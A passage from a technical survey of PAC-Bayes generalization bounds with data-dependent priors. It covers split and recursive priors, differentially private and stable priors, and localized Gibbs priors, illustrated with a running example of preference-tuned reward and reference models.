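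Mhammedi and others improved on plain splitting in 2019. They used S₀ to train a single predictor as well as the prior, then split the posterior's risk into that predictor's risk and the remainder, called the excess loss. The bound on the predictor's risk needs no KL term, and the excess loss varies less than the loss, so both parts are easier to bound. Both bounds still use only the held-out data.

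Wu and colleagues instead compare the posterior with the prior, multiplied by a constant γ between 0 and 1:

L(Q) = [L(Q) − γ·L(P₀)] + γ·L(P₀).

L(P₀) is the true risk of a predictor drawn at random from P₀. It can be bounded by treating P₀ as a posterior and measuring its KL divergence from a prior that uses no data. A posterior may depend on any part of the sample, so this bound can average the loss over all N examples, including those used to build P₀. The term in square brackets has P₀ as its prior and uses only the held-out examples. The developer must choose γ using S₀ alone, or pick it from a list fixed in advance and apply a union bound over that list.

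The developer can apply the same step to L(P₀) by dividing S₀ further, so that the data form parts S₁, …, S_T. The model at stage t trains on S₁, …, S_t, and its bound uses S_t, …, S_T, so S_t is used both to train the model and to test it.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They set γ = 1/2 throughout. When they split the data into eight parts, the first two had 469 images each, and each later part was about twice the size of the one before it, up to 30,000 images in the last.

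| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior that uses no data | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Prior from half the data | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Prior from half the data, with excess loss | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 parts | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 8 parts | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

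With only two parts, the recursive bound is looser than the excess-loss bound, and it becomes tighter only with more stages. On MNIST with eight stages, the bound for the first stage is 61%, but each later stage halves its contribution, so it has a weight of 1/128 in the final bound.

The baselines in this table are weak. A prior trained on half of MNIST gave a bound of 40.8% here, whereas Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got 2.8% with a fully connected network. The experiments show that recursion helps within Wu and colleagues' set-up, but they don't show that it would improve on a prior trained as freely as the one Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used.

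In the running example, a two-part recursion would make the bound worse. Suppose the tuned reference model is 1,800 nats from the earlier checkpoint and misorders 30% of the comparisons, the final model misorders 25%, and 15% are misordered by both. The bound on the reference model's error rate, computed on all 20,000 comparisons, is about 51%, and half of it enters the total. The excess loss adds about 24 percentage points, so the bound on the final model's error rate is about 50%, compared with 37% for the plain split.

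The plain split does better here because it ignores the 1,800 nats, the same omission that prompted the comparison with a held-out test. The recursive bound starts from a prior that has seen no data and includes a complexity term for every stage of learning, so a tight recursive bound would explain more than a tight split bound. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026), a textbook for courses at the University of Copenhagen, has a section on the recursive method.

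### Splitting preference data

A developer who applies the split bound to human preferences must not let the two parts of the data share labels. If a comparison's label influenced the reference model, that comparison belongs in S₀, whether the influence came through DPO, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, or the choice of which checkpoint to keep.

Preference datasets often contain several comparisons for one prompt, and the developer should put all comparisons for a prompt in the same part. Suppose a rater ranks four responses to a prompt, and the developer turns the ranking into six pairs. A random split of the pairs can put "A over B" and "B over C" in S₀ and "A over C" in S₁. The label in S₁ then follows from the labels that tuned the reference model, so the prior is not independent of that label.

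Comparisons that share a prompt are also not independent, so m should be the number of prompts. Maurer's bound still applies because it allows any loss between 0 and 1, including the average loss over a prompt's comparisons. If the 20,000 comparisons cover only 5,000 prompts, with four comparisons each, half of the data gives m = 2,500. With a KL of 300 nats, the bound on the gap is then 0.25, twice as large as before.

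The two parts can share prompts if raters label each comparison independently and the developer only needs a bound on new labels for the same prompts. Even when the bound is meant for new prompts, a prompt that users send often may appear in both parts by chance. These repeats are harmless, and removing them would make the held-out prompts less typical of what users ask.

When the hypotheses are responses, the developer must fit the reward model r̂ on S₁ alone. Fitting r̂ on all 20,000 comparisons would bring back the dependence between its errors and the reference model.

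Fewer comparisons make r̂ noisier. In the Gaussian example, suppose halving the data doubles the error variance from 0.04 to 0.08. The limit on how far r̂ overstates the true reward then rises from 0.2·√(2·KL) to 0.28·√(2·KL), but the KL is now measured from the tuned reference model. The split tightens the limit if the policy's divergence from the tuned reference model is less than half its divergence from π₀. Apart from the small logarithmic term, this is the same condition as for the split bound on weights.

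A developer can train the reference model on all 20,000 old comparisons, freeze it, and then collect new comparisons to serve as S₁, since these cannot have influenced the reference model. With 10,000 new comparisons and a KL of 300 nats, the gap is again 0.12. Raters can also judge responses from the current policy, whereas a held-out half of the old data contains only responses from earlier models.

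Everything that defines the prior has to be frozen, including the width of its Gaussian noise or the list of candidate widths. A company that tunes its reference model on the latest labels every month needs a fresh set of labels each time for the bound, or must keep measuring KL from an older checkpoint.

Neither a random split nor later collection removes errors that the same raters make in both parts.

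## Differentially private and stable priors

A differentially private prior lets a developer use all 20,000 comparisons both to build the prior and to compute the bound, instead of splitting them. Computer scientists developed differential privacy to protect people whose records are in a database.

### Differential privacy and max-information

Let A be a randomized algorithm that takes a dataset and returns a prior. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set B of possible outputs,

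Pr(A(S) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε·Pr(A(S′) ∈ B).

Replacing one comparison can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 10.5% when ε = 0.1, and by at most a factor of about 20 when ε = 3. Post-processing preserves privacy, meaning that anything computed from the output without looking at the data again is just as private. A Gaussian prior centred on privately chosen weights is therefore private.

The PAC-Bayes bound needs a related quantity, max-information. Write P_S for the prior built from S, and let S′ now be a fresh dataset, independent of that prior. The β-approximate max-information is the smallest k such that every event E satisfies

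Pr((S, P_S) ∈ E) ≤ e^k·Pr((S′, P_S) ∈ E) + β.

For the independent pair (S′, P_S), the probability that Maurer's bound fails for some posterior is at most δ′, which the developer can choose. For the real pair, this probability is therefore at most e^k·δ′ + β. To keep the total at δ, the developer sets β = δ/2 and δ′ = e^{−k}·δ/2. The bound's logarithmic term, ln(1/δ′), is then larger than ln(1/δ) by k + ln 2, so the max-information in nats is added to the KL term. In the example of the million scoring rules, a prior on the winning rule has a max-information of at most 13.8 nats, the same amount that the union bound adds.

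Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, point out that a small mutual information between data and prior is not enough to ensure that a bound holds with its stated confidence, because mutual information is an average. If the developer puts the prior on the winning rule one time in a hundred and on a random rule otherwise, the mutual information is below 0.14 nats, but a bound with δ = 0.001 would fail about 0.9% of the time, nine times the allowed rate.

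*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced max-information and showed that differential privacy limits it. One limit is εm, since replacing all m records one by one changes any probability by at most a factor of e^ε each time. If the records are independent, there is usually a much better one:

k ≤ ε²m/2 + ε√(m ln(2/β)/2).

The limit comes from revealing the records one at a time and tracking the logarithm of how much more likely they make the algorithm's chosen prior. Each record moves this logarithm by at most ε, but the increases and decreases largely cancel, so the average rise is at most ε²/2 per record. The second term covers random fluctuation around the average. For ε = 0.1, m = 20,000 and β = 0.025, the limit is 121 nats instead of 2,000.

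Max-information also adds up over successive steps, even when each step depends on the results of the last. This makes it useful for a developer who tests many models in turn on the same held-out comparisons. Blum and Hardt used related ideas to keep a competition leaderboard accurate while entrants repeatedly submitted models.

### The bound for a private prior

Putting this limit into Maurer's bound gives the theorem of Dziugaite and Roy. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the m examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the prior P_S comes from an ε-differentially private algorithm, then with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior Q satisfies

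kl(L̂(Q) || L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q||P_S) + ln(4√m/δ)) / m + ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/(2m)).

Flynn and colleagues describe how to use a differentially private prior in any PAC-Bayes bound, instead of one that is independent of the data, by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) + mε²/2 + ε√(m ln(4/δ)/2). They apply this method to policies learned from logged data.

In the running example, suppose a private prior reduces the KL divergence from 2,000 to 1,000 nats. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap between true and empirical risk depends on ε as follows.

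| ε | Nats added for privacy | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 121 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 963 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 10,209 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 90,628 | 1.51 |

At ε = 0.1, a model that misorders 25% of the comparisons has a true error rate of at most 42%, compared with 47% when the earlier checkpoint is the prior. At ε = 0.3, the bound is no better than the one from the earlier checkpoint. At ε = 3, the bound is vacuous because the term ε²/2 adds 4.5 nats per comparison, while the answer to a yes-or-no question holds at most 0.69 nats. Even if the model misordered none of the comparisons, Maurer's full version of the bound would only limit its true error rate to 99%.

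The table keeps the KL fixed, but a less private prior can follow the data more closely and so lower the KL. Dziugaite and Roy note that the best ε is often much less than one, which can be hard to achieve. Even a private prior that cut the KL to zero would beat the earlier checkpoint only if ε were below about 0.44. At ε = 0.1, the KL would have to fall to about 490 nats to match the split bound's gap of 0.12.

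### Drawing the centre from a Gibbs distribution

One way to choose a prior privately is to draw its centre at random from a Gibbs distribution over weights that favours a low average training loss, with inverse temperature τ. If the loss on one example varies within a range of length Δ, replacing that example changes the average by at most Δ/m. The exponent then changes by at most τΔ/m, and the constant that normalises the distribution changes by at most the same factor. A single draw is therefore private with

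ε = 2τΔ/m.

The usual training losses have no upper limit, so Dziugaite and Roy modify their loss to lie between 0 and 4. With the same range in the running example, ε = 0.1 allows an inverse temperature of 250.

This allows the data only a weak influence on the prior's centre. The KL divergence of a Gibbs distribution from its base is at most τ times the reduction in average loss. If the average loss falls from 0.69, the value for a coin flip, to 0.50, the distribution of the centre is at most 48 nats from its base. The trained model was 2,000 nats from a prior fixed in advance, so the assumption above that the KL halves may be optimistic.

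The same method can fix a training procedure that chooses its prior from the training data. Banerjee and Montúfar give the example of Entropy-SGD, which looks for wide regions of low loss and in effect optimises the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound on the same data. A variant by Dziugaite and Roy samples that prior with differential privacy.

### Priors that are close to private ones

Nobody can sample exactly from a Gibbs distribution over the weights of a large network. Dziugaite and Roy instead use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each step of gradient descent. Under some conditions, the distribution of the weights approaches the Gibbs distribution after many steps. An approximate draw may not be ε-private, so their theorem does not apply to it directly.

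They avoid this problem with the identity used earlier to correct for a tuned reference model. The developer measures the KL from a Gaussian prior centred on the SGLD weights, then adds a correction for centring the prior on a nearby exact draw instead. The correction is small if the two centres are close. In the running example, where the measured KL is 1,000 nats and the Gaussians have equal width σ, it is at most about 45 nats for centres one σ apart and 4.5 nats for centres 0.1σ apart.

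The prior in use can even reveal the whole dataset. A developer could encode all the comparisons in the tenth decimal place of the weights. This would destroy privacy but barely change the weights or the bound, because the bound depends on how much the data influence the prior's useful features, while privacy concerns everything an observer could extract.

But the developer cannot measure the distance to an exact draw without having one. Dziugaite and Roy assume that SGLD gets arbitrarily close with enough steps, but note that the number of steps may grow exponentially with τ.

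### What the experiments showed

Dziugaite and Roy compared their bound with a 2013 bound by Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor. The 2013 bound depends only on the inverse temperature, the number of examples and δ, so it must hold for every data distribution, including one with random labels.

They trained in two stages, both on all the training data. SGLD at a low inverse temperature, τ₁, produced the centre of the prior. SGLD at a higher inverse temperature, τ₂, then started from that centre and produced the posterior.

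The first dataset was synthetic, with 50 training examples and 100 held-out ones. Each input had four coordinates, a linear rule determined the labels, and the network had one hidden layer of 100 units. With τ₁ = 1, the private bound was much tighter than Lever and co-authors' bound at high inverse temperatures. The private bound still followed the test error at temperatures where the same network would overfit random labels. At very high inverse temperatures, it also became loose because the KL term was hard to estimate.

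The second dataset was MNIST, with 50,000 training images. The network was larger, and τ₁ was 1,000. The formula gives ε = 0.16, and the privacy terms added only about 1%.

| τ₂ | Test error | Bound with private prior | Bound of Lever and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 30,000 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 1 |

At τ₂ = 300,000 both bounds were 1. The private bound is otherwise better than the other bound in every row, but it gets worse as the network becomes more accurate, so choosing between these networks by this bound would mean picking the least accurate one. Much of the looseness comes from the KL estimate, which relied on 100,000 samples from the prior. Such samples rarely land on weights with a low training loss, so the resulting upper bound on the KL was very loose.

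No bound fell below the test error in any experiment. Dziugaite and Roy take this to mean either that SGLD had nearly converged or that the bounds were loose enough to hide the effects of imperfect convergence.

### Approximate privacy

The most common private method for training neural networks, DP-SGD, limits how far each example can move the weights and adds noise at every step. It gives only approximate privacy, where the inequality in the definition may fail by a small probability s. (The usual notation is (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but δ here is the failure probability of the bound.)

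Banerjee and Montúfar cite a result by Rogers and others that extends the max-information limit to approximate, or (ε, s), differential privacy for ε up to 0.5. Apart from constants, the max-information is mε² + m√(s/ε) and the allowance β is m√(s/ε). β enters the failure probability directly. With m = 20,000 and ε = 0.1, a β of 0.01 requires s to be about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. If s is 1/m, the formula gives a β of 447, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A privately trained reference model can therefore fail to give a bound even when its ε is small.

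Banerjee and Montúfar also extend the theorem for pure privacy to unbounded losses, provided the loss of every predictor has light tails.

### Privately trained reference models

Several groups use differential privacy when training language models on human preferences, to protect the people who gave the feedback. A reference model trained this way could serve as a private prior.

In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) covered both RLHF for summaries and reinforcement learning without human feedback, for example to generate positive reviews. They report competitive performance with strong privacy protection. But protection that is strong for a person can be too weak for a PAC-Bayes bound. With ε = 1, seeing the model can raise the odds of any guess about one label by a factor of at most 2.7. A rater might accept that, but in the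 running example it gives a bound of 0.53 on the gap. For any of these methods to improve on the earlier checkpoint, ε would have to be below about 0.44 and s zero or extremely small.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that much recent work protects only the preference label and treats the prompt and responses as public, while its own method protects the whole record. Label privacy is enough for the bound if the developer only wants the error rate that fresh raters would find on the same 20,000 pairs, because the limit on max-information then requires only that the labels be independent. A bound for new prompts requires a prior that is private with respect to the whole record.

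The same paper adds privacy only while training the reward model on comparisons. A policy trained on the private reward model is equally private by post-processing, as long as its training does not use the comparisons again.

Pure privacy is easy to achieve when the label is binary. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) defines ε-preference privacy for a single DPO example, and all the mechanisms it considers satisfy this definition with s = 0. The simplest is randomized response, which keeps each label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. At ε = 3, it flips 4.7% of the labels and the data remain useful, but the bound is vacuous. At ε = 0.1, the privacy penalty in the bound is small, but 47.5% of the labels are flipped, and the 20,000 labels together carry at most about 25 nats of information.

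Once the labels are private, a developer can train any number of reference models on them without further privacy loss. The same holds for synthetic data, such as the private preference dataset generated in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), which developers can reuse with different models and training methods. Choosing among the resulting reference models by their results on the original comparisons still requires a union bound.

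Noise can also protect the comparisons when the model picks a response. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses and returns the one with the highest reward score. Jain and Bhattad (*Privacy Without Regret*, 2026) add Gumbel noise to the scores before this choice, which gives ε-privacy and also implements KL-penalised alignment. They find that above a certain ε, the noise required for privacy is also the best amount of regularisation, so privacy causes no further loss in performance.

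A single response drawn from the KL-penalised policy π* is private for the same reason that a draw from a Gibbs distribution over weights is private. If one comparison can change any response's score by at most 0.001 and β is 0.1, the response is private with ε = 2 × 0.001/0.1 = 0.02. But privacy losses add up across responses, so a thousand responses could have a total ε of 20. The guarantee for one response therefore does not make the whole policy a private prior.

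### One comparison or all of a rater's comparisons

Differential privacy is defined by comparing two datasets that differ in one record. If a record is one comparison, the guarantee is much weaker for a rater who made many comparisons. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) states how much weaker it is for survey respondents. If a respondent supplied n records, protection of a single label at ε becomes protection of the respondent at nε for both randomized response and the exponential mechanism (the general method behind the Gibbs draw). The guarantee weakens more for DP-SGD.

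Suppose 100 raters each made 200 of the 20,000 comparisons. A reference model that is private at ε = 0.1 for each comparison is private only at ε = 20 for each rater, so changing all of one rater's labels could multiply the probability of an output by almost 500 million. By this argument, protecting each rater at ε = 0.1 would require ε = 0.0005 for each comparison. With the Gibbs draw, the inverse temperature would fall from 250 to 1.25, and the comparisons would have almost no influence on the prior.

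*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) aims to protect individual labelers with label privacy, which fully protects only those who gave a single label. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) instead defines neighbouring datasets as those that differ in all the labels of one user. This definition reduces to label privacy when each user gives one label.

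The bound requires independent records. If one rater's judgements share errors, the comparisons are not independent, so each rater counts as one record and m is 100 instead of 20,000. A KL of 1,000 nats then gives a vacuous bound even with perfect privacy. A model tuned with privacy for each comparison can still learn an error that one rater makes 200 times.

### Stability without privacy

Differential privacy limits how much replacing one training example can change the probability of any output. A developer may only be able to show that the replacement moves the trained weights by at most some distance c, the algorithm's stability coefficient. For support vector machines, a classical classification method, c shrinks roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of training examples.

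Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors*, use a Gaussian prior centred on the average of the trained weights over all possible datasets. Like the oracle prior, it is valid although nobody can compute it. The posterior is a Gaussian of the same width σ around the weights from the actual dataset. A stable algorithm rarely strays far from its average, so with high probability the KL divergence is at most

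(mc²/(2σ²))·(1 + √(½ ln(1/δ)))².

If mc² = σ², this is 2.5 nats for δ = 0.05, and the bound on the gap for 20,000 examples is about 0.02. But c is a worst case over all datasets, and proving that c is small is much harder for a deep network than for a support vector machine.

Maurer proves a bound for the case that matters for a reference model, in which the prior is centred on weights that a stable algorithm learned from the whole sample. If 12mc² ≤ σ², then with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior Q satisfies

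E_{h∼Q}[kl(L̂(h) || L(h))] ≤ (2·KL(Q||P_S) + 6V/σ² + ln(2√m) + 2 ln(1/δ)) / m,

where V is the average squared distance of the learned weights from their mean over datasets. V is never larger than mc², so the term 6V/σ² is at most half a nat. The main cost is the factor of 2 on the KL, which has the same effect as leaving half the data out of the bound. With a KL of 1,000 nats, the limit on the gap in the running example is 0.22, no better than with the earlier checkpoint.

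The condition on c is also hard to meet. In the running example, the oracle prior's average KL of 500 nats corresponds to V = 1,000σ², but the theorem requires V to be at most σ²/12. The developer would have to make σ about 110 times larger, or use a training method whose result depends much less on the sample.

In *PAC-Bayes Learning Bounds for Sample-Dependent Priors* (2020), Awasthi, Kale and colleagues studied priors that are deterministic functions of the sample, motivated by the common practice of pretraining and then fine-tuning on the same data. They require that replacing one example change the prior probability of every predictor by at most a factor of e^ε. The Gibbs prior of Rivasplata and colleagues meets this condition with ε = 2γ/m, where γ is the inverse temperature.

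Awasthi and colleagues' first bound on the gap is, apart from constants, √(KL/m + ε + ln(KL/δ)/m). An ε of 0.1 adds 0.1 under the square root, whereas the main privacy term in Dziugaite and Roy's theorem adds 0.005 to the corresponding sum. A refined version replaces the ε under the square root with ε² and smaller terms. It requires every predictor to have a minimum prior probability and adds a term ε·ln(m·KL/δ) outside the root. That term is about 2 in the running example at ε = 0.1, so the refinement helps only when ε is much smaller. Awasthi and colleagues consider their results incomparable with Dziugaite and Roy's, because choosing a prior randomly and choosing it deterministically are different settings.

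### Data collected in several rounds

All these results assume independent examples. Flynn and colleagues point out that the theorem for private priors therefore holds for logged data only if one fixed policy collected all of it.

A company that alternates between collecting comparisons and tuning its model does not meet the independence assumption. The labels from the first round influence the model that writes the responses for the second, so the rounds are dependent even if different raters judge them. Maurer thinks one of his bounds could probably be extended to data from a Markov chain, in which each example depends only on the one before, but in iterated RLHF a single early label can affect every response the model writes in later rounds.

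## Localized priors

A localized prior favours predictors with low true risk. This is allowed because the true risk depends on the distribution of comparisons, not the sample, so the prior needs neither a data split nor added noise. Nobody can compute such a prior, but it enters a bound only through the KL divergence of the posterior from it, which can be bounded using the sample.

### Replacing the true risk with the empirical risk

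Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, starts from the oracle prior, the average of the posteriors over all possible datasets. If each posterior is a Gibbs distribution that favours low empirical risk, their average should favour low true risk. He therefore approximates it with

P_γ(h) ∝ P(h)·e^{−γL(h)},

where P is a base distribution fixed in advance and γ is an inverse temperature. He expects the best γ to be lower than the inverse temperature of the posteriors, because an average of several distributions is usually more spread out than each of them.

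Write P̂_γ for the same distribution with the empirical risk L̂(h) in place of L(h). Writing out the KL divergence of a posterior Q from each and subtracting gives

KL(Q||P_γ) = KL(Q||P̂_γ) + γ(L(Q) − L̂(Q)) + ln E_{h∼P}[e^{−γL(h)}] − ln E_{h∼P}[e^{−γL̂(h)}].

The last two terms add up to at most zero when averaged over datasets. The reason is that ln E_P[e^{−γL̂}] is a convex function of the empirical risks, whose averages are the true risks, so Jensen's inequality applies. This leaves

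E_S[KL(Q||P_γ)] ≤ E_S[KL(Q||P̂_γ)] + γ·E_S[L(Q) − L̂(Q)].

Since P_γ is a valid prior, Catoni can use it in his bound for fixed priors, one form of which is

2γ(1 − γ/m)·E_S[L(Q)] ≤ E_S[2γL̂(Q) + KL(Q||P_γ)].

Inserting the limit on the KL term and collecting the terms in L(Q) on the left gives, for γ < m/2,

E_S[L(Q)] ≤ E_S[L̂(Q) + KL(Q||P̂_γ)/γ] / (1 − 2γ/m).

The unknown risks have disappeared from the right side. P̂_γ now takes the place of the prior, although it depends on the whole sample. Catoni also proves a version that holds with high probability. For γ below 0.48m, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

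L(Q) ≤ (γL̂(Q) + KL(Q||P̂_γ) + 2 ln(1/δ)) / (m(2 − e^{γ/m} − e^{−2γ/m})).

### The price of localization

The term γ(L(Q) − L̂(Q)) contains the gap that the bound is meant to limit. Solving for the gap raises the multiplier on the empirical risk and restricts the values γ can take. When Q = P̂_γ, the KL term vanishes, but the multiplier rises from 1/(1 − γ/(2m)) to 1/(1 − 2γ/m). With the 20,000 comparisons of the running example, it rises from 1.05 to 1.25 at γ = 2,000, and from 1.29 to 10 at γ = 9,000.

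Suppose the posterior is P̂_γ with γ = 2,000 and misorders 25% of the comparisons. The high-probability bound then limits its true error rate to 33%. If the base distribution misorders half of the comparisons, this posterior is at most 500 nats from it, and Maurer's full bound with 500 nats gives 35.5%. Localization therefore lowers the bound by only 2.5 percentage points here.

Localization helps even less for the trained model of the running example, which is 2,000 nats from its prior. It takes at most γ(L̂(P) − L̂(Q)) off the KL term and adds γ(L(Q) − L̂(Q)), so the net reduction is at most γ(L̂(P) − L(Q)). The base distribution has an error rate of about 50%, and the ordinary bound can only show that the trained model's is below 47%, so the guaranteed reduction is about 0.03γ nats. Even with the best constants and the most favourable KL, Catoni's bound only lowers the limit to about 46%.

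### The gain in the rate of convergence

*Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes* (2019) points out that even without localization, the KL term in Catoni's bound shrinks as 1/m, compared with 1/√m in the standard bound. Localization only removes a logarithm of m.

To see where the logarithm comes from, take a Gibbs posterior Q = P̂_λ with λ > γ. The terms that depend on the data then combine into an area under the curve of training error against inverse temperature:

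(λ − γ)L̂(Q) + KL(Q||P̂_γ) = ∫_γ^λ L̂(P̂_ξ) dξ.

Without localization, the integral starts at zero, where the base distribution makes many errors. Catoni defines the empirical dimension d as the largest value of ξ(L̂(P̂_ξ) − L̂_min) over all ξ, where L̂_min is the lowest empirical risk. In simple models, d behaves like the number of parameters. The part of the area above L̂_min is at most d·ln(eλ/d) if the integral starts at zero, and at most d·ln(λ/γ) if it starts at γ. For d = 100, λ = 10,000 and γ = 5,000, these bounds are 561 and 69 nats.

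The best λ usually grows with m, so the first logarithm grows too, while the second stays fixed if γ grows in proportion. In linear regression, *Risk bounds in linear regression through PAC-Bayesian truncation* (2009) uses this argument to remove a factor of ln m and reach a rate of d/m. For classification, Catoni's localized bound on the expected error rate, for the best λ, exceeds the lowest achievable error rate L* by

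4d/m + 2√(2dL*/m + 4d²/m²),

where d is now defined with the true risks. This shrinks as d/m if L* is zero, and otherwise only as √(d/m). Alquier explains that faster rates are possible when L* is positive if the labels meet certain conditions, for example if no label is close to a coin flip. Raters may well split almost evenly on many pairs of responses, so preference data probably don't meet this condition.

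Catoni's numerical example shows how much the constants matter. With 1,000 examples, d = 10, a lowest empirical risk of 0.2 and δ = 0.01, his localized bound limits the error rate to 0.332 for a posterior at an inverse temperature of 693. His bound without localization gives 0.355 for the same posterior. The simplified high-probability bound above, which he applies to a posterior at an inverse temperature of 200, gives 0.475. He advises practitioners to try the simplest bounds first, because the more elaborate ones have looser constants and improve on them only when the sample is large compared with the number of parameters. Language models tuned on human feedback are in the opposite situation, with far more parameters than comparisons.

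### The theorem of Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor

Catoni's bound still requires an estimate of KL(Q||P̂_γ) or of the training error at many inverse temperatures. Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor derived a bound that needs neither estimate in *Distribution-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors* (2010) and again in *Tighter PAC-Bayes bounds through distribution-dependent priors* (2013). It applies only to the posterior Q = P̂_γ and uses the localized prior P_γ with the same γ.

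The log-ratio ln(Q(h)/P_γ(h)) equals γ(L(h) − L̂(h)) plus a constant. Adding the KL divergences in the two directions cancels the constant, and dropping one of them leaves

KL(Q||P_γ) ≤ γ(L(Q) − L̂(Q)) + γ(L̂(P_γ) − L(P_γ)).

Maurer's bound with prior P_γ limits both differences at once, because it holds for every posterior, including P_γ itself. Write ℓ for ln(2√m/δ). By the simplified form of the bound, the first difference is at most √((KL(Q||P_γ) + ℓ)/(2m)) and the second is at most √(ℓ/(2m)). Solving the resulting inequality for the KL gives

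KL(Q||P_γ) ≤ γ²/(2m) + γ√(2ℓ/m),

and putting this back into Maurer's bound gives the theorem:

kl(L̂(Q) || L(Q)) ≤ (γ²/(2m) + γ√(2ℓ/m) + ℓ) / m.

Flynn and colleagues state it with 4√m in place of 2√m. Dziugaite and Roy state it with ℓ outside the square root, which is also correct but looser. By Pinsker's inequality, the theorem limits the gap between true and empirical risk to

γ/(2m) + √(ℓ/(2m)).

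In the running example, with δ = 0.05, the limit on the gap is 0.065 at γ = 2,000 and 0.51 at γ = 20,000. Dziugaite and Roy's version gives 0.084 and 0.54. A posterior that misorders 25% of the comparisons therefore has a true error rate of at most 31% at γ = 2,000. At γ = 20,000, the term γ²/(2m²) alone is 0.5, and the limit on the error rate is 74%, which is higher than the 50% error rate of random guessing.

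Flynn and colleagues adapt the theorem to policies learned from logged data, using importance-weighted rewards. Unlike the theorem for private priors, their version remains valid when the policy that collects the data changes in response to earlier data. They note that a good base distribution still helps, because the posterior can then reach a high estimated reward with γ close to zero.

London and Sandler's bound for an unknown logging policy uses the same principle, replacing a distance that cannot be computed with one measured from the logs.

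### Random labels

The right side of Lever et al.'s theorem depends only on γ, m and δ. Dziugaite and Roy object that the bound must therefore be loose at any γ for which some data distribution would make the posterior overfit.

The earlier example of memorised labels, in which the raters and the rules drawn from the base distribution all choose at random, shows how loose the bound can be. Every predictor has a true error rate of 50%, but the Gibbs posterior puts odds of e^{γ/m} to 1 on the rater's choice in each training comparison, so its training error is 1/(1 + e^{γ/m}). Any bound that depends only on γ, m and δ must allow for the gap between these two error rates.

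| γ | Limit on the gap from the theorem | Gap with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| 20,000 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 0.49 |

A better proof could therefore improve the limit at γ = 20,000 by at most a little more than half. At γ = 100,000, even the best possible bound of this kind would be nearly useless, since a model with no training errors could still perform at chance on new data.

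This matters because useful models cannot be trained at low inverse temperatures. Dziugaite and Roy found that weights sampled at high inverse temperatures overfit random labels but not real ones, so the theorem gives vacuous bounds for models that generalize well. In their comparison with private priors on handwritten digits, the bound was already vacuous for a network with 7% test error.

The objection does not apply to Catoni's bound, because it contains the measured training error. In its general form, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of the Gibbs posterior Q = P̂_λ satisfies

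(1 − aL(Q))(1 + bL(Q)) ≥ exp(−(A + 2 ln(1/δ))/m),

where a = 1 − e^{−λ/m}, b = e^{γ/m} − 1, and A is the area under the training-error curve between γ and λ. It requires b < a, which limits the inverse temperature of the prior to below 0.69m but allows any higher one for the posterior.

With λ = 20,000, γ = 2,000 and the random labels of the example, the bound limits the true error rate to 50.3%, almost exactly the correct value. If the labels are real instead, and the raters' inconsistent choices keep the training error at 25% over the whole range, the limit is 37%, compared with 74% from the theorem of Lever and co-authors.

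For a large network, however, the developer would have to measure the training error of Gibbs distributions over the weights, and nobody can sample from these exactly. The bound also has two inverse temperatures to tune. In 2021, Alquier knew of no application of localization to neural networks.

### Two rounds on the same scores

A reference model tuned on the proxy reward r̂ with penalty β₁ is, in the ideal case, an earlier model π₀ reweighted by exp(r̂/β₁). If the developer then trains a policy on the same r̂ with penalty β₂ and this reference model, the exact solution is

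π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(r̂(x, y)/β₁)·exp(r̂(x, y)/β₂).

The exponents add, so the result is π₀ reweighted at an inverse temperature of 1/β₁ + 1/β₂. With β₁ = β₂ = 0.2, the policy is the same as one trained directly from π₀ with a penalty coefficient of 0.1.

The same holds for distributions over predictors. If a developer reweights a base distribution twice in a row using the same comparisons, at γ = 2,000 each time, the posterior is a Gibbs distribution at γ = 4,000. The theorem of Lever and co-authors then limits the gap to 0.115. Counting only the second round would give a limit of 0.065.

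Localization lets the developer keep the tuned model as the prior while accounting for the first round of tuning. In Catoni's bound, P̂_γ is the result of the first round, and the developer measures the KL divergence of the final posterior from it. Using the same feedback in both rounds only worsens the constant. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) gives a related bound on the risk of a single predictor drawn from a Gibbs posterior, using a Gibbs prior built from the same sample at a different inverse temperature.

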